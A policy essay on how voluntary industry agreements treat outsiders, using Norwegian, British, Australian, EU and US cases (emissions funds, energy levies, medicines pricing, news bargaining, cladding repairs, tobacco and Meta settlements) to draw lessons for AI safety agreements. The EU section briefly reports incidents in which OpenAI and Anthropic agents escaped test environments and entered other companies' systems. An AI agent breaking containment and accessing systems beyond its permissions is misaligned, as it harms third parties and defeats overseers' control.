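The state has kept the arrangement going. The tax had risen to NOK 25.59 by 2024, and that June the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2024) approved a longer exemption. The agreement was due to end in 2025 but now runs to 2027. The Fund is seeking a further extension and commissioned a study of how a higher tax would affect business if the agreement lapsed (Vista Analyse, 2024).

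### Britain's energy levy and its discounts

Britain allows a comparison that Norway does not. The Climate Change Levy, a tax on the energy that businesses use, took effect in April 2001. Companies in energy-intensive industries feared it would make them less competitive, so the government offered them Climate Change Agreements. Trade associations negotiated targets for each sector's energy use or carbon emissions, and a plant that signed up paid only 20% of the levy.

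Members beat their early targets comfortably. The agreements may have worked, perhaps because negotiating a target made managers notice savings they had overlooked. But the targets may also have been easy. Energy use per unit of output tends to fall as companies replace old machines. If it falls by 1.5% a year without any policy, it drops 14% in ten years, so companies would meet a 10% target without any extra effort.

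Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014) tested this with plant-level data from the official census of British manufacturing. They compared plants by whether they were eligible for an agreement, rather than by whether they joined one, because the plants with the most to gain from the discount were the most likely to join and already differed from the others. At first, only plants with certain polluting processes could enter an agreement, so a plant's discharges of pollutants helped determine its eligibility. The comparison isolates the effect of the discount, provided that the discharges did not themselves affect how energy use changed after 2001.

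Plants that paid the full levy cut both their energy use per unit of output and their electricity use by roughly a fifth compared with plants inside the agreements. The study found no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or closures. The discount was meant to protect companies that supposedly couldn't bear the tax, so these results weaken the case for it.

An earlier working paper from the same project, *The impacts of the Climate Change Levy on business*, explains why the comparison understates the effect of the discount alone. Members had targets as well as a lower price. If the targets had any effect, they narrowed the difference between the two groups, so the discount alone must have raised energy use by at least the amount observed. The unadjusted estimate measures the combined effect of the discount and the targets, and on that measure the package did worse than the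 tax.

The levy on electricity began at 0.43p per kilowatt-hour. A member plant that used 100 million kilowatt-hours a year paid £86,000. On the estimate above, the same plant outside the agreement would have used about 80 million and paid £344,000. The government therefore collected £258,000 a year less from the plant, which used about 20 million kilowatt-hours more. The agreement worked as a subsidy, and it would have done so even if every member had met every target.

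The evidence comes from one industry and the levy's first few years. An important difference is that the Norwegian Fund charges its members and spends the money on emissions cuts, while Britain replaced the levy with only a target for firms that joined.

### British medicines and a gap that kept moving

Drug companies that sell branded medicines to Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pay back part of their sales revenue when NHS spending grows faster than an agreed limit. Most do so under a voluntary scheme that the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England negotiate with the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. LexBlog's *UK government sets out 2026 branded medicines statutory scheme repayment rate* (2026) explains that a statutory scheme applies by default to any supplier that has not joined. A company that leaves the voluntary scheme therefore still has to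 make repayments.

The members' rate has swung widely, as these percentages of sales show. From 2024 they apply to newer medicines only.

| Year | Voluntary scheme |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.1% |
| 2022 | 15.0% |
| 2023 | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 15.1% |
| 2025 | 22.9% |
| 2026 | 14.5% |

AbbVie and Eli Lilly, two large American companies, left the voluntary scheme in January 2023, when the rate jumped to 26.5%. They moved into the statutory scheme, but the government also raised its rate for 2023, so leaving worked better as a protest than as a way to save money. The companies that stayed negotiated a new voluntary scheme, which began in 2024.

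Members cannot predict their own rate well. Under DHSC's *The 2024 voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing, access and growth* (2025), the rate is based on the combined sales of companies in both schemes and parallel imports (medicines that traders buy more cheaply abroad). Fast growth at a company outside the agreement can therefore increase what members pay.

The gap between the schemes widened in 2025. The government doubled the statutory rate from July, according to an ABPI headline cited in the notes to ABPI's *VPAG payment rate for newer medicines will be 14.5% in 2026* (2025). The statutory rate for 2026 was 24.3%. EMJ GOLD's *VPAG 2026 rate set at 14.5%, post US tariff deal* reported that companies had until December 16 to choose between that rate and the voluntary scheme's 14.5% for newer medicines. A company with £100 million of eligible sales would pay £24.3 million under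 the statutory scheme and £14.5 million under the voluntary one.

Six months later, most of the gap had gone. Britain had made a trade deal with the United States that capped the voluntary rate at 15%. Britain also promised to keep the two schemes in "broad commercial equivalence", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Branded medicines levy cut under statutory scheme*. In June 2026 the government cut the statutory rate for the year to 16.5%. The company with £100 million of sales now saves £2 million by being a member, instead of the £9.8 million it expected in December.

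Making the two schemes equivalent is reasonable if the aim is to stop companies from avoiding a payment by leaving the voluntary one. The statutory scheme does that well, but it gives companies almost no financial reason to join the voluntary scheme, which therefore has to keep its members through other terms that they helped negotiate. The episode also shows that a company can't count on the gap between the schemes staying as it was when the company signed. In this case, a foreign government bargaining over tariffs strongly influenced the gap.

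### Australia's charge on search and social media

Australia's News Bargaining Incentive replaced the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, under which a platform could avoid paying publishers by removing news from its service. Meta blocked news on Facebook for a time in 2021, and in 2024 it declined to renew its deals with publishers. The new charge applies whether or not a platform carries news.

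Parliament passed the law on August 20, 2026. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*, it took effect on August 27 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group owes the charge if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users, or a search service with more than 10 million, and earns over A$250 million a year from advertising on those services in Australia. The charge is 2.75% of that advertising revenue. The tax office uses revenue from two financial years earlier, so a company can't reduce this year's charge by selling fewer adverts this year.

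A platform can reduce the charge by paying publishers for news. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cuts the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one cuts it by A$2. The platform can deduct these payments from its taxable income, but not the charge. A platform with A$1 billion of relevant revenue, assuming it pays Australia's 30% company tax, has these choices:

| A$ million | Before company tax | After company tax |
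|---|---|---|
| Pay the charge | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Deals with large publishers only | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Deals with small publishers only | 13.75 | 9.6 |

An early version of the plan would have cancelled one dollar of charge for each dollar spent, according to *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the law. Under that version, a platform would have paid the same before company tax whether or not it made deals with publishers. The extra credit gives platforms a reason to make deals.

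Two rules spread the money around. A platform gets no offset unless it has new spending with at least eight separate news groups, and spending with any one group can offset at most a quarter of the charge. Deals with four large publishers, at about A$4.6 million each, could still cancel the whole A$27.5 million. KPMG mentions no minimum deal size, so the other four deals might be tiny.

The government kept adjusting the terms until the last day. Its draft charged platforms 2.25% of all their Australian revenue. In August it narrowed the base to advertising revenue and raised the rate to 2.5%. Daniel Mulino, the Assistant Treasurer, said in an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that this would target the part of the business that uses news while keeping the total about the same. Critics quoted in AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) thought the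 change weakened the push towards deals. The government raised the rate to 2.75% on the day the bill passed. The cap on one publisher's share fell from 25% to 17% and went back up within about a week, after the large publishers Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

If platforms pay the charge, the government passes the money to news businesses, mostly according to how many journalists they employ. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), Mulino said the government would rather raise nothing. Publishers may not share that preference. ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News* reports official estimates of A$200–250 million a year from deals, against A$350–400 million if the platforms pay the charge. Publishers as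 a group would therefore receive more if the platforms refused to deal, and a publisher with a large newsroom can hold out for an offer larger than its share of the charge revenue.

The early signs are poor. In November 2026 Google gave notice that it would end an agreement worth about A$3 million a year with an alliance of some two dozen small publishers, and blamed the new law. HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz* (2026) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the company has deals with 90 Australian news companies and will sign no new ones. Nominally, the law rewards this kind of spending most. Google's decision may be because the offset is not refundable. A platform whose other deals already cancel its charge saves nothing this year by adding more, although it can carry the excess forward. Google may also be bargaining, or planning to pay the charge.

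Timing could have weakened the incentive too for companies that report by calendar year. According to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes Parliament*, deals count only if the parties finalise them before the platform's reporting period ends. For these companies, the first period ended in December 2025, eight months before the law passed, so they presumably had to rely on deals they already had, helped by looser rules for the first year.

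The law exempts stand-alone AI chatbots that answer without searching the internet, but it still covers search engines that use a language model to summarise their results. A company can therefore avoid the tax by moving users to an exempt service, much as platforms once escaped the older code by dropping news.

### How wide to make the gap

The discounts in the four schemes cover almost the whole range.

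| Scheme | Full rate | Members' rate | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, shipping, 2016 | NOK 19 per kg | NOK 4 | 79% |
| Norway, oil and gas, 2016 | NOK 19 per kg | NOK 11 | 42% |
| Britain, electricity, 2001 | 0.43p per kWh | 0.086p | 80% |
| British medicines, December 2025 | 24.3% of sales | 14.5% | 40% |
| British medicines, June 2026 | 16.5% of sales | 14.5% | 12% |
| Australia, large publishers | 2.75% of adverts | 1.83% | 33% |
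| Australia, small publishers | 2.75% of adverts | 1.38% | 50% |

Members' rates are not directly comparable, because Norwegian companies can get their payments back as grants and Australian platforms receive news content for theirs. Clearly, a wide gap between members' and non-members' rates can still get companies to join an agreement in large numbers, as it did in Norway. In Britain the wide gap did damage, because the levy was reducing energy use and the discount removed four fifths of the levy for members.

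A levy on AI output would be different, because charging for tokens makes them more expensive but doesn't make a model safer. A discount would have little useful price effect to weaken, so a government could exempt members entirely without repeating the British loss. Any safety benefit would then depend entirely on what the agreement requires of its members.

There is still a case for charging members something. Suppose the levy is $2.875 per million tokens and members get an 80% discount. On sales of 10 trillion tokens a year, an outsider would pay $28.75 million and a member $5.75 million. The $23 million gap is the same as under the earlier levy of $2.30 on outsiders alone. The members' money could go into a common fund on the Norwegian model and pay for evaluators. Large sellers would contribute most, and small developers that couldn't afford their own audit teams could draw on the fund.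 That would lower *C* for the developers that a levy on sales is least able to push into an agreement.

### Who decides what members must do

Companies know far more than governments about how cheaply they can improve, and in three of the four schemes they helped to write their own obligations. Norway's business organisations agreed one collective target for their members, which spares the state hundreds of negotiations. But any one company's cuts barely affect whether the group succeeds, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The grants and action plans exist partly to solve that problem. Britain's trade associations bargained sector by sector and had an obvious interest in targets their members would reach anyway.

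Australia avoided targets by having Parliament fix the amount of spending and the number of publishers, and leaving each deal to two parties with opposing interests. A publisher has no reason to accept a token payment as a favour to Google. An AI scheme could copy this by letting developers offset a levy with what they spend on outside evaluation, at a credit of, say, 150%. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture, at $200 million a year, would then cancel a $300 million levy. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may want to please it, whereas a publisher gains nothing by going easy on Google. The rule that no one recipient can account for more than a quarter of the charge would help, because the Accenture contract could then cancel only $75 million, and Anthropic would need at least three other evaluators to cancel the rest.

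The 2026 White House Accord is an example of a lax agreement. If Congress taxed tokens and exempted every company that had signed it, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would owe nothing, in return for a promise that nobody could show they had broken. A newcomer would have to pay the tax or make the same promise. If the government also controlled who could sign, the tax would protect the incumbents from competition without leading to any additional testing.

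Whether an exemption is wasteful also depends on its aim. If the aim is to get companies to take new precautions, exempting Anthropic for giving outside evaluators deep access achieves nothing, because Anthropic promised that access before anyone offered it a tax break. By the British standard, such an exemption is a subsidy. But if the aim is to stop rivals from undercutting a company that already takes precautions, the exemption is meant to reward existing practice. A government has to choose between these aims, because the first requires targets beyond what members do now, while the second requires only proof that they keep doing it.

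For the first aim, the Norwegian rule on action plans is probably more useful than a negotiated target. It requires members to list what is technically feasible and justify what they leave out, so the party that knows most has to do the explaining. A member developer would list the safety tests available for its kind of model and defend each one it skipped. Someone outside the company would still need to know enough to notice if a test was missing from the list.

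## Binding outsiders by rules or by exclusion from the market

A levy lets a company choose between joining an agreement and paying to stay out. Governments can also exclude companies that refuse to join from the market, as England threatened to do to housebuilders in 2023. Or they can put the main duties into law so that they bind everyone, as the European Union and three American states have done with AI developers. Britain passed a law that would have made being sued very expensive for newspapers outside an approved regulator, but no government brought it into force.

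### England's threat to housebuilders

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017, and thousands of other blocks of flats turned out to have dangerous cladding (the panels on their outer walls). In 2022, 49 developers signed a public pledge to repair buildings they had built. On January 30, 2023, the government asked them to turn the pledge into a binding contract by March 13. *Developer remediation contract* requires each signer to fix every life-critical fire safety defect in buildings at least 11 metres high that it built or refurbished in England in the 30 years to April 2022, and to repay taxpayers for any repairs they have already funded.

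On the same day, the government announced the Responsible Actors Scheme. A 2022 Act already allowed ministers to stop a property developer that refused to join from starting projects, including those with planning permission. Such a developer would also lose building control approval, the official confirmation that construction meets the regulations.

*Developers sign Gove's building safety contract* reports that 39 companies, including the ten biggest housebuilders, signed the contract by the deadline. Michael Gove, the minister responsible for housing, named the other 11 in Parliament the next day. Ten days later, he said that four of the 11 had signed and that any eligible company that still refused would "need to find a new line of work" (Hansard, 2023). He also notified the London Stock Exchange of the scheme because it might move share prices.

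By April 5, only four companies had yet to sign the remediation contract, according to The Construction Index's *Galliard and Emerson sign Gove's remediation contract*. The Responsible Actors Scheme opened on July 21, and IFSEC Global reports that by the end of that month only Abbey Developments and Rydon Homes had not signed. Rydon signed in September, and Abbey was the last to sign. The government's list of banned developers, *Responsible Actors Scheme*, had no names on it when officials last updated it in August 2024.

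The ban was a heavy penalty compared with the cost of signing. The 39 early signers expected to pay at least £2 billion in total, an average of about £51 million each, while a company that refused would lose all its new projects in England. However, a ban can't influence a company that has already decided to stop building there.

It is hard to say how many developers would have signed without the threat, because it came with the contract. Scotland offers a rough comparison. In October 2025 its government asked nine large developers to sign a similar contract by the end of the month. Inside Housing's *Major house builder signs Scotland's developer remediation contract* reports that Persimmon signed first, nearly two months late, and five more companies followed in March 2026. Six of nine signed in about six months, against 39 of 50 in six weeks in England. The article mentions no ban on companies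 that refuse. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but the difference is what one would expect if the threat led more developers to sign.

### What the signatures produced

Developers have been much slower to make repairs than to sign up. The housing ministry's *Building Safety Remediation* (MHCLG, 2026) lists 2,621 buildings with life-critical defects that developers have promised to fix or pay for, more than twice the 1,100 that ministers first announced. By April 2026, three years after most companies had signed, developers had started work on 1,264 of them (48%) and finished 596 (23%).

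*Developer Remediation Contract Data Release* (2026) gives figures for each company, counting only buildings that developers are repairing themselves. Work had not begun on 1,311 of these 2,456 buildings, and 494 of the 1,311 had no clear start date. Barratt Redrow had not started work on 390 of its 522 buildings.

These figures also make it possible to check whether companies that signed under pressure do less than willing ones. Seven of the 11 that Gove named have figures of their own:

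| Developer | Buildings to repair | Started or completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ballymore | 19 | 11 |
| Lendlease | 39 | 21 |
| London Square | 39 | 38 |
| Telford Homes | 98 | 6 |
| Dandara | 19 | 3 |
| Galliard | 48 | 20 |
| Rydon | 16 | 15 |
| **All seven** | **278** | **114 (41%)** |
| **All other developers** | **2,178** | **1,031 (47%)** |

Without Telford Homes, the reluctant signers would be at 60%, well ahead of the others. Rydon, which held out until September, had finished 14 of its 16 buildings. The threat therefore doesn't seem to have produced companies that sign and then do nothing. The slow progress is a problem with the contract in general.

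In theory the government can expel a member for a material or persistent breach, which would put the company on the banned list. An unstarted repair isn't necessarily a breach, though, and assessing old buildings takes time. Expelling one of the country's largest housebuilders would also cut the supply of new homes, which every recent government has promised to increase. The government could threaten 11 companies much more easily when 39 others were still building.

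On October 14, 2026, the government introduced a bill for a second law, which requires whoever must maintain a building's outer walls, often the freeholder, to make unsafe cladding safe. According to Fladgate's *The Cladding Bill* (2026), those who fail to do so can face up to two years in prison and repeated penalties of up to £500,000. Developers carrying out repairs under the contract are exempt from the new duties. The tax exemptions in Norway and Britain also spare members a burden that falls on others, but this one is backed by criminal penalties.

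### The EU's optional code and compulsory law

The EU's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Every provider must document its models, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and report serious incidents.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies may decline to sign it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

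A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, then mainly checks whether the company is keeping to the code. If the Commission fines a signer, the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account. An outsider has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that outsiders compare their own measures with the code's and explain the differences. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Staying out therefore means more paperwork and less certainty about what will satisfy the regulator, but no separate charge.

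Meta chose in July 2025 to stay outside the code and accept this burden. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and complained of legal uncertainties. Meta was still outside in August 2026, though it signed the unenforceable White House Accord the following month. xAI, which called the copyright rules an overreach, signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

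If Kaplan is right, signers have accepted more than the law requires, and an outsider can undercut them even though the law binds both. If he is wrong, Meta has given up the easiest way of showing compliance and gained little. Nobody can settle this until the Commission rules on an outsider's alternative measures, and by early December 2026 it had only asked questions.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

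The duties carried no penalties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office prefers to start with informal talks with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its "first tool of choice".

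The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Some may have had an excuse, since the Act gives models released before August 2025 more time. Even so, after a year in which the law was binding but carried no penalties, the regulator apparently still knew little about dozens of companies.

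The most serious questions have gone to two companies that signed the code. On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies don't always know what their own agents have been doing.

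Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 5 that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Signing doesn't protect a company from investigation, nor should it, because an agreement that shielded its members from the law would give careless companies a reason to join.

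Fines deter companies only if they expect the Commission to impose them. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion saves €50 million a year by skipping required tests. The maximum fine is €300 million, so skipping the tests is profitable unless the company thinks it has at least a one in six chance each year of getting the full fine. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the AI Office has about 145 staff, that the researcher Théophile Touzet estimates 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and that this work would probably need more than 150. Fining American companies could also provoke the US government, which has repeatedly objected when EU digital rules affected them. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which a large developer would probably fear much more than a fine, but it hasn't used that power either.

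### The press law that no minister would use

Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 came out of the Leveson inquiry, a judge's investigation of the British press after journalists at the News of the World hacked people's phones. Parliament wanted newspapers to join a regulator that met set standards and offered cheap arbitration. Membership was voluntary, but section 40 changed who would pay the legal costs if someone sued a newspaper over its reporting.

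In English courts the loser normally pays most of both sides' costs. Section 40 would generally have required a publisher outside a recognised regulator to pay both sides' costs even if it won, while a publisher inside one would generally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost. Judges could depart from either rule if the result would be unjust.

Take a libel claim with a one in ten chance of winning £100,000, where each side would spend £300,000 on lawyers and the loser pays everything. (The figures are invented.) The expected results are:

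| Average result, £ | Ordinary rule | Section 40, publisher outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | −530,000 | +10,000 |
| Publisher | −70,000 | −610,000 |

A sensible claimant with a weak case would drop it under the ordinary rule, but under section 40 the claimant risks nothing by suing. Weak claims therefore become worth bringing, and a publisher that has done nothing wrong expects to lose £610,000 on each one. The penalty also grows with the number of people a newspaper annoys, so it would be heaviest for investigative reporting and close to nothing for a gardening magazine. This is why *Media Bill supporting documents*, the government's case for repeal, warned of a chilling effect on press freedom.

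Section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister ever made one. Most national newspapers had joined a body that refused to seek official recognition, so the penalty would have fallen on almost the whole national press. Guy Black, a peer and newspaper executive, told the House of Lords that the section held "a gun to the head" of a free press. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing from the newspapers' trade body, also pressed for repeal, and Parliament repealed the section in May 2024.

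Supporters of section 40 thought the government had given in to newspaper owners. Basha argues in *Protecting public interest journalism* that ministers slowly shelved every meaningful reform the inquiry proposed. Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* reports that some peers called the repeal the result of a "wicked" deal. The repeal may have been due both to pressure from the owners and to a serious fault in the law, which punished publishers even when they won in court. Publishers could also do unusual damage to any politician who enforced it.

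A law might require AI developers outside a safety agreement to pay the legal costs of people who sue over harm from their models. It would be less objectionable if it applied only when the developer lost, because a careful developer would then have little to fear. But under the English rule the loser already pays the winner's costs, so this narrower law would matter only in places like the United States, where each side normally pays its own lawyers.

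### State laws that ask for no signature

Three American states have imposed obligations by law without first making a voluntary agreement. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue over $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

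These laws bind companies that have signed no agreement, so an outsider can't free ride by keeping its safety plans secret or hiding its incidents. But each company writes its own framework. A company that promises extensive testing has to pay for it, so one that promises little still has an advantage, with lower costs and fewer commitments to break. The Illinois audits could reduce that advantage if auditors judge whether a framework is adequate, but not if they only check that the company followed it.

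The fine is also small. In the earlier two-company example, staying out was worth $23 million a year, so a $1 million fine would not change the decision to stay out even if the state imposed it every year. The fine may be enough to enforce the duties in these laws, because publishing a document and reporting an incident cost little, but it would be far too small to enforce an agreement on pacing.

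The laws' sponsors seem to accept that the laws don't reach that far. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 3, 2026) called on the leading labs to agree at once on a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. The sponsors did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They had just passed three binding laws, and the agreement they asked for was voluntary and included nothing to deal with a lab that refused.

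### Credibility, speed and small firms

England's ban worked as a threat partly because most of the industry had already signed, so the government could have excluded the remaining 11 companies without stopping housebuilding. Under Section 40, by contrast, almost everyone was outside. A government that wants to exclude AI developers would therefore do better to sign up the largest ones first. It would also have to consider their customers. Construction sites can't move abroad, and the housing regulations made exceptions to protect innocent third parties from the ban. Withdrawing a widely used model would disrupt every business that had built products on it, and both those businesses and the developer would put pressure on the government. A ban could stop the developer of an open-weight model from selling new versions in the country, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

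The measures also took very different lengths of time to bind anyone:

| Measure | Law passed | Binding on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| England, Responsible Actors Scheme | 2022 | July 2023 |
| EU, duties on AI models | 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Britain, section 40 | 2013 | Never; repealed in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |
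| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

England got its 39 signatures in six weeks, before the detailed regulations existed, because Parliament had passed the necessary power the year before. Ministers could announce the contract, the deadline and the ban on the same day. A government that began drafting a law only after AI developers had refused to sign couldn't do that. But the power alone isn't enough. Section 40 was on the statute book for more than ten years, and each year that ministers didn't bring it into force made it less likely that they ever would. An enabling law for AI would be more convincing if it set a date on which exclusion began unless the legislature voted to stop it.

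Small firms are safest under the American laws, which exempt them. They were most exposed under section 40, where a single lawsuit could have bankrupted a local newspaper. EU law falls in between. Its maximum fine is never below €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a developer with €50 million in sales, compared with 3% for a large company. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small developer is unlikely to face the maximum, but it can't be sure of that in advance.

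England started with larger developers and those with several unsafe towers. Rydon Homes still refused to sign for months because, it said, it was the only small company the government had singled out, according to Housing Today. A small builder owes less under the contract because it has fewer buildings to repair, which is fairer than a fixed charge. But the ban would end the whole business of a company that builds only in England, whatever its size. For AI developers, even the cost of membership might not fall with size, because testing a dangerous model costs roughly the same whether its developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A rule that excluded anyone who skipped the tests could therefore close down a small developer that wanted to comply but couldn't afford them. Exempting small developers, as the states do, would leave a dangerous model untested until its developer's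 revenue passed the threshold.

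## Making settlement payments depend on what outsiders do

Two American settlements link what members pay to the conduct of companies outside the deal. England's repair contract does not, so a housebuilder that signed it owes the same whatever its competitors do. Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, members may pay the states less when outsiders gain market share. Under the August 2026 judgment between Meta and most American states, Meta pays more if its rivals accept similar duties. In both cases a state gets less money while the outsiders stay out, which gives it a reason to pursue them.

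### The tobacco adjustment

The tobacco clause, called the non-participating manufacturer adjustment, cuts members' payments if they lose more than two percentage points of market share compared with 1997 and an independent economic consulting firm finds that the settlement's disadvantages were a "significant factor" in the loss. A state keeps its full payment if it had its escrow law in force all year and "diligently enforced" it. The other states absorb the part of the cut that the diligent states escape, up to their entire payments for the year.

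For losses of up to about 17 points, the cut is three times the number of points lost beyond the threshold:

cut = 3 × (threshold − members' market share)

The figures for 2003 sales come from NAAG (2023), the association of state attorneys general. The original members had 83.87% of the market and the companies that joined later had 7.77%, for a total of 91.64%. The threshold was 97.58%, so members were 5.94 points short. Tripling that shortfall gives a possible cut of 17.83% in their payments. The cut was worth $1.06 billion to the original members and $86 million to the later ones, about $1.15 billion in all.

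Tripling makes the clause much more generous than simple compensation. Members owed about 33.5 cents a pack in 2003, before inflation. If they lose one more pack in every hundred that smokers buy, the cut rises by three percentage points. This saves them about one cent on each of the 91 or so packs they still sell, or roughly 92 cents for one lost sale. If members earn less than that on a pack, they are better off as a group losing the sale and collecting the cut. But they can't count on collecting it, because a state that enforces its escrow law owes them nothing.

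### Ten years to judge one year's enforcement

In March 2006 the consulting firm found that the settlement had been a significant factor in members' losses for 2003. The remaining question was which states had been diligent, a term the settlement did not define. Members contested the record of most states, and they could withhold the disputed money or pay it into a separate account until the question was decided. Many states wanted their own courts to decide it, while members wanted a single national arbitration. Almost every court sent its state to arbitration, but the dispute over where to decide the question took years.

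In September 2013 a panel of three former federal judges ruled on the 15 states whose records were still in dispute. The judges considered, among other things, how much escrow each state had collected, how many outsiders it had sued and what staff it had assigned to the work. Nine states passed, while Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Pennsylvania failed.

By then about twenty states and territories had settled with the companies, so nobody would ever rule on their diligence. This mattered a great deal to the six that failed, because the size of a state's loss depends on how many others share it. Missouri's position shows the effect. The cut of $1.15 billion implies total payments of about $6.4 billion, and Missouri's 2.27% of that was $146 million. The six failing states together held about 14.7% of the payments. If the settling states held 45% (an assumption, to keep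 the sum simple), Missouri's loss could have come out in three ways:

| Treatment of the states that had settled | Missouri's loss |
|---|---|
| All count as diligent | $146 million, its whole payment |
| Their part of the cut is cancelled | $97 million |
| All count as having failed | $44 million |

The arbitrators cancelled the settling states' share. Courts in Pennsylvania and Missouri later held that this changed the agreement their states had signed, and reduced the two states' losses. In the example, the second and third treatments differ by about $53 million, close to the $50 million that Missouri's attorney general had tried to recover in exchange for repealing the escrow refund.

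The ruling covered a single year, and the same questions arose for each later year's sales. By NAAG's figures, the possible cuts for 2003 to 2022 total $19.9 billion. Most states have chosen to settle, giving up some of the disputed money to get the rest. For later years, these settlements rely more on counts of outsiders' cigarettes, including those for which nobody made an escrow deposit, and less on rulings about diligence. Washington State was still reaching settlements in 2025 and 2026, more than twenty years after the first disputed sales.

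State attorneys general complain that member companies abuse the clause by claiming the largest possible cut every year, whatever a state's record, and keeping the money until the state gives in. The state then has to prove that it was diligent, with evidence that may be ten years old, while schools or hospitals wait for funds the legislature had expected. The companies answer that they agreed to pay forever because the states promised them the escrow law. Outsiders had 8.36% of the market in 2003, and only the states could make them deposit their escrow. If a cut were never possible, the companies would have no remedy when a state ignored its own law.

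The companies' argument supports having some clause of this kind, but it is a weak argument for this one. Nine of the 15 contested states turned out to have done their job, yet each spent years proving it. The delay also weakened the incentive that justified the clause. An official who decided in 2003 whether to hire another inspector could not have learned before 2013 what the decision had cost. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of $146 million ten years away is worth about $90 million today, and by then someone else will probably be in office to answer for it.

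### Meta's judgment and its three rivals

In Meta's case, state attorneys general claimed that the company designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the harm. A trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled less than ten days later without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment (a settlement that becomes a court order) on August 26 and that it took effect the next day. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

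Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps, with exceptions for messaging and long videos, and block them at night. It must also estimate users' ages and submit to an outside auditor. Part of the settlement payment and some stricter limits depend on what three other companies do.

The judgment names Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and all three must qualify before Meta owes the extra money. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes three ways a rival can qualify. It can enter a settlement or other binding commitment with substantially similar terms, a state or federal law can impose equivalent duties on it, or it can adopt such duties voluntarily and have its compliance verified. PPC Land describes this verification as certification by an independent auditor. Each rival must also be bound to check ages at least as strictly as Meta does and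 to undergo outside audits for at least five years.

Bansal and Hendrix add that the rivals must take on comparable monetary obligations. This is hard to reconcile with the legislative route, since a law on teenagers' screen time would bind TikTok without making it pay the states.

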